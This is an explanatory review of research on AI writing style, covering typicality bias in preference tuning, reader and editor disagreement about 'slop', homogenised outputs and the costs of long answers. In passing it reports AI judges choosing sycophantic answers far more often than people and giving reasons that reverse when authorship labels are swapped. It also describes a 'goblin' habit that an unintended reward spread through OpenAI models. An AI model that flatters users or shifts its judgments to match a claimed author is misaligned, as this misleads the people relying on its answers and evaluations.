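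The nearest test concerns what Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call typicality bias, a preference for text that sounds familiar. They measured how typical an answer was by the probability that a base model assigns to it. They then took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. In their model of the process, the reward for an answer is its true usefulness plus a bonus for typicality:

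reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model)

If α were zero, raters would have no such bias. Zhang and colleagues estimated it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. They also showed that, among equally useful answers, preference tuning raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.1 for β, that power is 6. If the base model told one joke twice as often as another equally good one, the tuned model would tell it 64 times as often as the other (2⁶). In one of their illustrations, a model answers five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about getting mugged.

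This supports part of Stech's argument, since raters do favour conventional text when correctness is equal. It doesn't show that disagreement among raters is the reason, because they might all share a mild preference for the familiar.

A model with this bias can still write in other ways. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, and factual accuracy didn't fall on their tests. More capable models gained more.

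Preference tuning also doesn't always have the same effect. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of post-training and finds that the same method reduces variety by different amounts depending on the data used earlier in training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the human text it should match.

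Some habits come from particular training examples. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that half of 20,000 AI stories contained a lighthouse, and in the samples it shows, the keeper is often called Elias. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### AI judges and larger reward models

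Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge answers, which could strengthen these habits if those models also favor them. When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their pairs to three commercial models, the models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

*Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked six commercial models to pick 20 requirements for a story from a list of 200, divided equally among style, events, characters and setting. The models picked style requirements 1.78 times as often as requirements about events, and telling them to aim for quality or creativity made no meaningful difference. GPT-4.1 picked style 11% less often when asked for the requirements that were easiest to carry out than when asked what would make the best story, which is evidence against the explanation that models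 favor style because they find it easy.

Picking requirements from a list is very different from judging finished stories, and Jung and colleagues only cautiously suggest that AI judges may have the same bias. The results for sycophancy are better evidence because models and people judged the same complete answers.

Larger reward models seem to rely less on style. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, treating users' votes as preferences. Early in training, a model agreed with voters on 82% of the pairs in which they had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. With more training, the second figure rose and the first stayed about the same. The models' choices also tended to correlate less with length or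 formatting as data and model size increased, though still more than the votes did.

Better reward models can therefore correct the exaggeration that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, but not a preference that raters actually have. In the 55% example, the reward model was already perfect, and the language model still ended up writing long answers almost every time.

### Training text, house style and instructions

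An older explanation is that models copy the style of their training data. Interviewed in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026), the computer scientist Mustafa Ocal says that developers give more weight to high-quality sources, and that the great authors and journalists in those sources use em dashes constantly. He explains "delve" the same way. This is an expert's untested opinion. It doesn't easily explain why GPT-6 Astra uses far fewer em dashes than people do, as Druck found, or where "nuanced" comes from, since the base version of Llama hardly used it.

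*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) traces models' use of the em dash to the large amount of web text written in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type, and proposes that post-training then amplifies the habit. This fits the evidence better than training text alone, because em dash rates differ widely between developers whose models learned from much of the same web text. Developers' later choices help determine whether the habit appears in what readers see.

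Some of those choices are deliberate. OpenAI once offered a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's models used the word "goblin" 175% more often after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. OpenAI had not meant to reward the word. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the company found the reward for sounding nerdy tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

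The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI says in *Where the goblins came from* that it retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many examples containing the word in its instruction-tuning data.

Companies can also control style through system instructions, which the model receives along with the user's request. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* describes an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were strictly relevant. Such an instruction can hide a habit without removing it from the model, so the same model may write differently in two products.

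## Do readers agree on which prose is bad?

Dislike of a text's style can count as evidence about its quality only if two people who read the same text tend to reach the same verdict. Researchers have run versions of this test with copy-editors, trained novelists, keen readers and ordinary chatbot users.

### Copy-editors agree on passages more than on texts

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 specialists, most of them in language technology or writing, to define slop. The specialists mentioned irrelevance most often, followed by factual errors and repetition. Shaib and colleagues then sorted the answers into seven faults, four concerning information and three concerning style.

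They then hired professional copy-editors with 15 to 30 years' experience. Three of these editors read news articles, some by people and some by models, and models' short answers to search queries. For each text, an editor first decided whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and named the faults. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, so the researchers could compare their judgments.

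The editors often picked out the same passages. The overlap rate between any two editors' highlights was between 0.64 and 0.80. Some of that overlap must be chance, since one editor highlighted an average of 12.6 passages per article and another only 3.7, and the measure does not correct for chance.

They hardly agreed at all on which texts were slop. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

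κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two people always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. The editors called 36% of the texts slop on average. Two people who each picked 36% of the texts at random would both pick 13% of them (0.36²) and both leave out 41% (0.64²), so they would agree on 54%. The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, which correspond to agreement on about 48%, 54% and 59% of the texts if each editor called 36% of them slop.

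Disagreement on this scale limits how accurate the editors could be, even if every text had a right answer. When two editors disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so a pair that agrees on 59% of texts can be right at most 79.5% of the time on average, and only if every shared verdict is correct. If 36% of the texts really were slop, someone who never called a text slop would be right 64% of the time.

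Differences in strictness are unlikely to explain kappas this low. If one editor were just harsher than another, the harsher one would also have condemned every text the lenient one did, and kappa would usually be well above zero. The editors seem to have weighed the faults differently. Four faults, all to do with information, predicted one editor's verdicts. Only low density (many words that convey little) predicted another's, and no single fault reliably predicted the third's.

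Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa can look poor when a label is uncommon, so they also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 for the verdict on whole texts was still low, ranging from 0.07 to 0.21, although one pair reached 0.42 on news articles alone. The table gives AC1 for each fault.

| Fault | What it covers | Agreement (AC1) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Wrong, invented or misleading information | 0.75 |
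| Bias | One-sidedness, or a missing point of view | 0.73 |
| Density | Many words that convey little | 0.55 |
| Coherence | Poor organisation or inconsistency | 0.51 |
| Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the task | 0.24 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or unsuitable language | 0.24 |
| Structure | Repetition and formula | 0.15 |

The editors agreed most about factual errors and least about repetition and formulaic writing, which are among the critics' most common complaints. But factual errors and bias were the rarest faults, so the editors agreed about them partly because they found nothing to mark. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is low for all seven kinds of fault, from 0.01 for tone to 0.18 for factuality.

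Across all the texts, irrelevance, low density and poor tone best predicted that annotators would call a text slop, and the three differed little in strength. The first two are faults of content or function. The annotation guide gives the example of somebody who asks how to improve a marathon time and is told that running is good for the heart. In news articles, the predictors included tone, coherence, density and relevance, while in answers to search queries, the strongest were factual errors and poor structure.

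AI judges couldn't reproduce the editors' labels. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini called only 3% to 8% of the texts slop, compared with about a third for the editors, and their agreement with the editors was close to chance. But the editors barely agreed with one another either, so even a perfect imitation of one editor would have scored badly against the other two. The models' trouble in locating faults is stronger evidence against them, because the editors did overlap in where they found faults. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it found something wrong in about as many articles as the editors did, but its highlights covered only about 3% of the text the editors had marked. All three models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

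### Too neutral for students, too promotional for Wikipedia

Readers also disagree about what is wrong with AI prose. For *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed 74 high-school and university students in Vermont about what makes writing seem AI-generated. They also collected 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors used to flag pages as AI-generated between October 2024 and September 2026, about half of them with a reason.

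The students described AI writing as "super neutral", "unemotional" and "soulless", while the Wikipedia editors complained of "promotional tone" and text that was "too enthusiastic". The students also contradicted one another. Different students recognised AI by its flowery language, its plainness, its mistakes and its lack of mistakes. One student said AI writing had both "extremely formal" grammar and many grammatical errors.

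Morgenstern and colleagues explain this with the linguistic concept of pragmatic infelicity, in which well-formed language fails because it doesn't suit the occasion. Neutrality seems wrong in a message between friends, who expect each other to have feelings and opinions, and enthusiasm seems wrong in an encyclopedia, which is supposed to be neutral. They cite as evidence how often people used words such as "too" and "overly". One student objected to dashes because they were "kinda out of place" in an informal conversation, which implies that the same dashes would be fine elsewhere.

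This explanation is plausible, but the contradiction between the groups is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because they weren't judging the same texts. The students described AI writing in general, while the editors flagged particular articles. A chatbot may be neutral when asked about a quarrel with a friend and promotional when asked for an article about a restaurant. Boggia found that models use the "not X but Y" pattern at very different rates in different genres. Both groups could therefore be right about the writing they had seen.

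The Wikipedia tags also show how a community can agree without each member examining the text for themselves. In December 2025, about 80% of the reasons given for the tags named a feature of the writing. By September 2026, fewer than 20% did, and more than 80% cited an outside authority, such as the editors' guide to the signs of AI writing or a noticeboard where the community discusses suspect pages. Editors who rely on the same guide agree partly because they share it. Three editors also placed about 70% of the tags, so there were far fewer independent opinions than tags.

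Both groups were identifying AI text, which isn't quite the same as judging it bad. But the mismatch they describe is close to a complaint that the text doesn't suit its purpose. Someone who finds a chatbot's message too formal for a friend has noticed a real fault in that message, but has learned very little about whether the same model can write a good legal letter.

### Trained writers and general readers

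Training in creative writing seems to make readers' judgments more consistent, at least when they compare two passages. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages by graduates of leading American writing programmes with passages by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each passage was up to 450 words long and imitated one of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Readers saw a human passage beside an AI one, without labels, and chose the better written. Of the readers, 28 had a master's degree in creative writing, and 516 were college-educated people recruited online.

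In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it had to imitate. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The prompting figures are approximate because they are converted from published odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82.

| How the model wrote the passage | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
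| From instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| After fine-tuning on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The trained writers mostly rejected the prompted passages, and they agreed with one another moderately well (κ = 0.41), so asking one literary professional gives some idea of whether others will dislike a passage. The general readers leaned slightly towards the AI passages, but their kappa was only 0.08, which means one reader's choice was almost no guide to another's.

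Fine-tuning then reversed the experts' preference, and their agreement rose to 0.67. They had consistently disliked the models' usual style. AI-detection software also recognised the passages they rejected, flagging 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, explained about 16% of the link between a high detection score and the experts' dislike, so most of what put them off must lie in something the researchers didn't measure. Fine-tuning changes a model, so the result doesn't show that the ordinary GPT-4o could have written the better passages with a different prompt.

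These findings have limits. The trained readers also wrote the human passages, although none judged their own. The three models date from 2024, and readers can't tell from a 450-word passage whether a writer can sustain a novel.

To find out what experts and lay readers value, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, measured 17 features of 1,471 stories from five earlier studies. These features included sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotion. For each of 101 readers, they then statistically modeled which features predicted the reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how the themes developed, how varied the rhetoric was and how the emotions rose and fell.

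This would explain why some studies found that AI stories beat human ones and others found the opposite. A fluent story with a thin theme would please the first group and bore the second. But each of the five studies used only one kind of reader, and the stories differed too. The critics compared professional authors with models, for instance, while business students judged film synopses by average writers. Some of the apparent difference between readers may therefore come from the stories they read.

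### Do people share a favourite model?

The overall ranking on the voting site Arena may not match what any particular person likes. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested this in *Personalized Benchmarking* with 115 active users of the site, then called Chatbot Arena. They ranked the models separately for each user and calculated each personal ranking's correlation with the overall one. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relationship.

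The average correlation was 0.43 when Gârbacea and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts a model's score after every vote. It was only 0.04 when they used the Bradley–Terry method, which finds the scores that best fit all of a user's votes together. (The first section gives the same formula for reward models.) With Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that a single leaderboard is misleading as a guide to which model a person should choose.

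The data don't support so strong a conclusion. A user needed only 25 votes to be included, and the votes covered about 20 models. Even a user with 60 votes would see each model only about six times. If that user truly preferred a certain model in 60% of comparisons, there would still be a 46% chance that it failed to win a majority of its six. Personal rankings built from so few votes would differ from the overall ranking even if everyone had the same taste.

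Gârbacea and colleagues found some evidence of real differences between users. They predicted each person's Elo scores for the models from the topics and writing style of that person's questions, with 35% less error than if they had assumed everyone was average. But they tested this on only 18 people and chose the prediction model's design based on its results for the same 18, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Users surely differ in which model they prefer, but this study can't show by how much.

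Readers may disagree partly because their own writing styles differ. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), people talked with a chatbot, then rated how much they had liked the conversation and how similar the chatbot's style was to their own. The two ratings were closely correlated, at 0.75 in conversations about personal experiences and 0.67 in conversations about facts. Outside judges who read the same conversations rated the similarity differently from the participants and agreed little with one another. People may enjoy a style like their own. But because the same person gave both ratings at the same time, enjoying a conversation may instead have made the chatbot's style seem more like theirs.

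People don't always prefer their own writing, though. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political propositions. An AI model then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, notes or numerical rating of the proposition, which the person could edit freely. In 63% of 4,503 cases, people preferred the AI version to their own, while in about 16% they preferred their own, and in the rest they had no clear preference. About half of those who chose the AI version said it reflected their opinion better.

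More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted versions 9.5 points higher for clarity and 23.4 points higher for informativeness, so the average reader of these paragraphs had no general dislike of AI prose. But the human paragraphs came from members of the public completing a survey, and the AI helped the weakest writers most. A professional writer might have preferred the original more often.

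The same readers also thought the AI-assisted writers held more extreme political opinions, a change most writers said they didn't want. In a second experiment, Röttger and colleagues warned writers about such effects before they chose, but the warnings did not reliably change how often people edited the AI version or preferred it.

### Does dislike come from knowing that a machine wrote it?

The writers in that experiment knew which version came from AI and mostly preferred it anyway. But *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) cites several other studies in which people judged content less valuable or lower in quality when they believed AI had produced it. To measure how much a judgment depends on the label, researchers need to keep the text the same and change only the stated author.

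Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used *Exercises in Style*, a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one story about a bus journey in 99 styles. They took 30 of his versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write a version in each style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. For each style, 556 people chose which of the two versions matched it better. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the correct names, and a third saw the names swapped.

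| Labels | People chose the AI text | AI judges chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

With no labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions. Their preferences differed by 13.7 percentage points between the correct and swapped labels, so the label affected at least roughly one choice in seven. That is a substantial effect, but the text may have determined most of the other choices. The gap may also overstate the effect of the word "AI", because the human label named Queneau and his translator, and a famous name could have impressed people. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels, but only with AI judges.

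The label had less influence where people could check the answer. One exercise forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. People chose this faulty version less often when it carried Queneau's name, although only about 30 people saw it under each label. The AI judges chose it more often under his name, 64% of the time compared with 29%, and one praised it for leaving out the letter "e".

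The 13 AI judges were about 2.5 times as sensitive to the labels as people were. The reasons they gave for their choices also sometimes reversed when the labels were swapped. With the correct labels, one model praised the strange spelling of the translated Cockney version for its "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent". With the labels swapped, another model called the same version "nearly incomprehensible". An AI judge's explanation of why a text is badly written may therefore depend on who it has been told wrote it. Haverals and Martin didn't ask people for reasons, so they can't say whether people's explanations also change with the label.

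Even when authors' names are hidden, readers' guesses about who wrote a text can influence their judgments. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), 15 keen readers each compared published human translations of two recent novels with AI translations, without knowing which was which. They read about 8,000 words of each version straight through, then, after at least a day's break, compared the two in passages of about 300 words.

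After reading the long excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, too few to rule out chance. Passage by passage, they preferred it in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%), a statistically significant difference. They also highlighted about 101 words in every 1,000 as bad wording in the AI versions, compared with 43 in the human ones. This dislike can't have come from a label. The readers complained most often about the AI versions' sentence structure, and some said they had to stop and reread. But preferences varied widely between books, and in one novel readers chose the AI version of 88% of the passages.

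Two readers judged each book, so Ferstler and colleagues could also measure agreement. The two readers chose the same version of a short passage 64% of the time, and 80% of the time when both had a strong preference. For the long excerpts, they agreed on only 6 of 15 books. In the slop study, copy-editors similarly overlapped on which passages were faulty but disagreed about whole texts. Other readers are therefore more likely to share a complaint about a particular sentence than a verdict on the whole text.

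The readers couldn't reliably tell which translation came from AI. After reading both versions, they guessed correctly in 17 of 30 comparisons, which is close to chance. Yet in 28 of the 30, they believed the version they preferred was the human one. They may have assumed that the better version was human, or liked a version more because it seemed human. One reader who preferred the human translation attributed it to AI because of its em dashes.

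Calling a text AI-generated can therefore be a way of saying one dislikes it. Morgenstern and colleagues showed the Vermont students a short exchange about ghosting, in which one speaker dismisses the other's reply with "this feels very chatgpt". Several students took the remark as an attempt to shut down the other speaker that had little to do with who or what had written the reply. Readers will overestimate how often AI text is bad if they judge by the texts they believe are AI-generated, because they attributed many of those texts to AI for being bad.

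Some people change their standards when they learn who wrote a text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes how writers reacted on discovering that a passage they had preferred came from AI. Some questioned their own criteria for good writing, and many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing. Some began to see the purpose of writing as lying in the process and the writer's intention instead of the quality of the result. That is a coherent reason to value human work, but it applies to AI text however good the prose is, so it isn't evidence that the prose is bad.

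## Are generic or long answers worse answers?

Readers disagree about much of AI prose, but anyone can check two of the most common complaints without relying on taste. Comparing an answer with other answers shows whether it is generic, and timing someone reading it shows how much time its length takes up. Neither test settles whether the answer is worse, because that depends on what the reader wanted it for.

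### Sameness shows only across many answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked language models for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave exactly the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The motto is serviceable, and someone who saw only one copy would have little to complain about, but it becomes a problem when a rival page has it too.

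Genericness in this sense is a property of a set of answers. A single text can be good even if it is nearly identical to what every other user receives, and a reader who calls one text generic is guessing what the others look like.

Jiang and colleagues measured how similar chatbots' answers are by taking 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collecting 50 answers to each from every model. They reported 25 models in detail. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Two texts score 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, so switching to another chatbot would bring little variety.

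Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores are hard to interpret. The original study, by Jiang and colleagues, compared them only with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which share neither topic nor vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues caution that this comparison is just a reference point for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor in which time is a river and one in which it is a thief.

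| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| To the same request, whatever the ideas | 61% |

Answers to the same request passed the threshold over a thousand times as often as answers to unrelated requests, but two to three times as often under the stricter comparison. The sameness is real, but much of the original score came from the answers being about the same thing.

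Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. If two people each asked one of these models, chosen at random, there would be about a 65% chance that both got a river. But the answers about time were among the least varied for the 12 topics in the experiment, and people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. Nobody has measured how often people would choose a river today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human answers but didn't use it because they suspected that AI had written most of them. So there is good evidence that models repeat themselves and one another, but no evidence yet that they do so more than people would.

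The repetition doesn't seem necessary for good answers. Jiang and colleagues took 50 of the requests and had 25 people rate each of 15 answers per request. Individual raters often disagreed, but different answers to the same request often had similar average ratings, so a model could often give a different answer that people would rate about as highly on average.

### Is published writing becoming more alike?

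If many people publish text that a few models wrote or polished, published writing should become more uniform. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for this in about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The University of Southern California study appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. For each month from 2018, the researchers scored the complexity of the writing and calculated the variance of the scores, which shows how much the texts differed in complexity.

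After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance fell in all three collections. It had already been falling among the abstracts, but the decline became nearly three times as steep. The amount of AI text in one month also helped to predict the variance in later months for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. This timing can't prove that AI caused the change, and some of the uniformity may come from people who don't use it. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak*, Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study, says that such people start to write like a language model because they want to sound influential.

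In an experiment that gives more direct evidence, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They found that rewriting reduced the variance by 21% to 50%, although it rose in one test, when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts. All three models are old, and newer ones might have a different effect.

The rewriting mostly preserved the meaning. In 87% of cases, the original and the new version had a similarity score above 0.95. But these scores are too coarse to detect every lost detail. One of the study's sample passages describes a prisoner strapped to a chair. When asked to make it more concise, GPT-3.5 cut the details that the straps were leather and the chair was wooden, along with the mention of the narrator's wrists.

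Rewriting by a model also removes some information about the writer. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the study, reports that software became six percentage points less accurate at identifying authors' personal characteristics once a model had rewritten their texts. That loss matters to a psychologist who looks for signs of depression in a patient's writing, but not to someone reading a plumber's quotation.

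### When sameness is harmless and when it is the fault

If a thousand parents ask for the dose of a medicine for a child of the same age and weight, they should all get the same answer, and so should people who ask about the same legal deadline. But even here, sameness can mislead a parent who checks one model's answer against another's, because the parent may take their agreement as confirmation when both models learned the same mistake.

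Someone who asks for ideas usually wants something that other people don't have. Jiang and colleagues asked models to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, and both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Either description would work for a shop with no competitors, but if two rival shops used them, neither would stand out, and helping a shop stand out is much of the purpose of a product description. Fiction has the same problem, since a reader who enjoys one story about Elias the lighthouse keeper may resent the tenth.

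According to USC Dornsife, researchers from the group that studied published writing have also argued that varied thinking makes groups more creative and better at solving problems. If so, a company whose staff all take their ideas from one chatbot could lose some of that benefit, even if each idea is good. But the measurements of published writing concern style, so they can't show that people's ideas are converging too.

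Advice can also be generic because it doesn't address the person's situation. Suppose two people ask whether to accept a job abroad, and one mentions a seriously ill parent at home. If both get the same list of advantages and drawbacks, the model has ignored the fact that matters most. The person with the ill parent can notice this without seeing the other answer. This is a stronger complaint than the one about the motto, because the answer fails its reader even if nobody else receives it.

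### What length costs the reader

Verbosity is length that adds nothing the reader needs, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. A 600-word answer about a blown fuse may be tedious for an electrician but barely enough for someone who has never opened a fuse box.

Suppose, though, that 200 words would have been enough. At 240 words a minute, the other 400 take 100 seconds to read. A person who reads 30 such answers a day spends 75 minutes on them instead of 25. The extra words make up for this only if they save as much time elsewhere. If each mistake they prevent would take five minutes to fix, they have to prevent one in at least a third of the answers. People who skim lose less time, but they may skip the sentence that would have prevented a mistake.

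Length might also affect whether readers notice errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals whether each of 15 GPT-5 answers to reasoning questions was correct. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the answers. They estimated that readers caught the error 54% of the time in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones.

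This is weak evidence for an ideal length. The longest answer had only 150 words, which is short for a chatbot. The answers of different lengths also responded to different questions, and there were only seven errors across the three lengths, so the medium answers may just have contained the errors that were easiest to spot.

### Do models write more when they are unsure?

People often ramble when they don't know the answer. If models did the same, long-windedness would be a warning sign as well as a nuisance. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, tested 14 models on questions with correct answers of at most three words. They told the models to be as concise as possible and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. One verbose response to a question about the size of a dataset (3,029 items) was "It is very large". Another, to a question about what costumes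 some teenagers had to wear (bunny costumes), listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit.

On average, concise responses contained 12 percentage points more of the correct answer's words than verbose ones. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 58% when verbose and 49% when concise on one set of questions about long documents. In the four models whose uncertainty the researchers measured, longer responses were associated with greater uncertainty. The researchers suggest that when no informative word stands out as the likely next one, a model generates a safe word, such as the start of a restatement of the question, and then several more to finish the sentence.

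That explanation is plausible for answers of a few words, but it may not apply to the 600-word ones that people complain about. Tests with other models and longer outputs give mixed results. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that false answers tended to be longer, and that checking length alone often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods did. Across the ten best models in *MolecularIQ* (2026), failed attempts at chemistry problems were longer than successful ones. But on the hard Korean questions in *KAIO* (2025), most models showed no detectable difference in length, and GPT-5 wrote more when it was right, averaging 8,807 tokens for correct answers and 5,532 for wrong ones. Outputs that long probably consist mostly of the model's working, which users may never see, so their length is weak evidence about the finished prose.

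A more recent test suggests that length is nearly useless as a general warning. According to *Pinocchio* (2026), someone who knew only the lengths of one right answer and one wrong one could pick the right one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If a reader used length to sort answers into two equal halves, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3 at best, lower than the 1.5 that counted as weak evidence in the first section.

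Long answers can also be less reliable simply because they contain more claims, even when each claim is just as likely to be true. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of being entirely correct, and one with fifteen has a 46% chance.

In practice, later claims also tend to be less accurate. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that when researchers asked models for five facts in one request, accuracy fell by about 5% with each successive fact. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same decline within long answers and attributes much of it to earlier mistakes leading to further ones. Length itself also reduced accuracy somewhat, but this effect soon levelled off.

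Asking a model for detail can also make its answers less faithful to their source. In an experiment in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a model answered 50 questions about supplied passages, once in a short sentence, once with no instruction about length and once in detail. Longer answers tended to be less faithful to the passages. The correlation between length and faithfulness was −0.56 for one set of questions but only about −0.25 for the other two, too weak to rule out chance. However, a statement that goes beyond the passage may still be true.

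### What an instruction to be brief does

If length caused errors, asking for shorter answers should prevent some. The most striking evidence for this is in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026), which found that small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems. When Hakim limited the models to 50 words for maths and 10 for reading comprehension, the accuracy of four larger models rose from about 40% to 66%, while that of three small ones fell by 3 percentage points. Hakim's explanation is that large models elaborate too much and introduce mistakes as they go.

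But Hakim had picked those problems because large models did badly on them, so changing the prompt had far more room to help than to harm. That may not explain the whole gain, since accuracy fell when the models had to answer with no reasoning. Shorter answers also didn't close the gap on questions that required combining information from several sentences. Most importantly, Hakim didn't test the limits on the other 1,370 problems, so we don't know whether they would raise a model's accuracy overall.

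Instructions to keep answers short made most models worse at resisting misinformation in a test by the French company Giskard, which sells tools for checking AI systems. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, asked 17 models questions with false premises, such as which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. One answer named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two governments. With the instructions for short answers, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, by up to 20%.

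Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that an effective rebuttal needs space, since the model has to point out the false premise, explain the error and give the correct information. That can't be quite right, because "No country has such a plan" is a rebuttal of only six words. More likely, models treat a request for a few words as a request for a direct answer, and a direct answer accepts the premise. In that case the harm comes from how models follow the request for brevity, and a better-trained model could be both brief and right.

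A strict length limit can also cut off a reply before the model corrects itself. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) challenged a small Qwen model's answers and recorded whether it changed them. The model corrected 12% of its wrong answers when its reply was limited to 96 tokens, and 43% when the limit was 1,024. With the longer limit it also abandoned correct answers more often, but its accuracy still rose by 5.7 points after the challenge, compared with a fall of 1.3 points under the shorter limit. In a run with a 256-token limit, the model corrected 47% of wrong answers when it finished its reply and 19% when it ran out of room. These results are a reason not to truncate a model's reply, but they don't show that a well-edited short reply would be worse.

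### The defence of length

The best argument for a longer answer is that a short one can be accurate and still leave out what the reader needs. Readers who know little about a subject benefit most from the extra detail and are the least able to tell when it is missing. For example, "Yes, you can take that painkiller" may be true for most people but dangerous for someone who takes a certain other medicine. A pharmacist would know to ask about the other medicine, but a patient who has never heard of the interaction would have no reason to.

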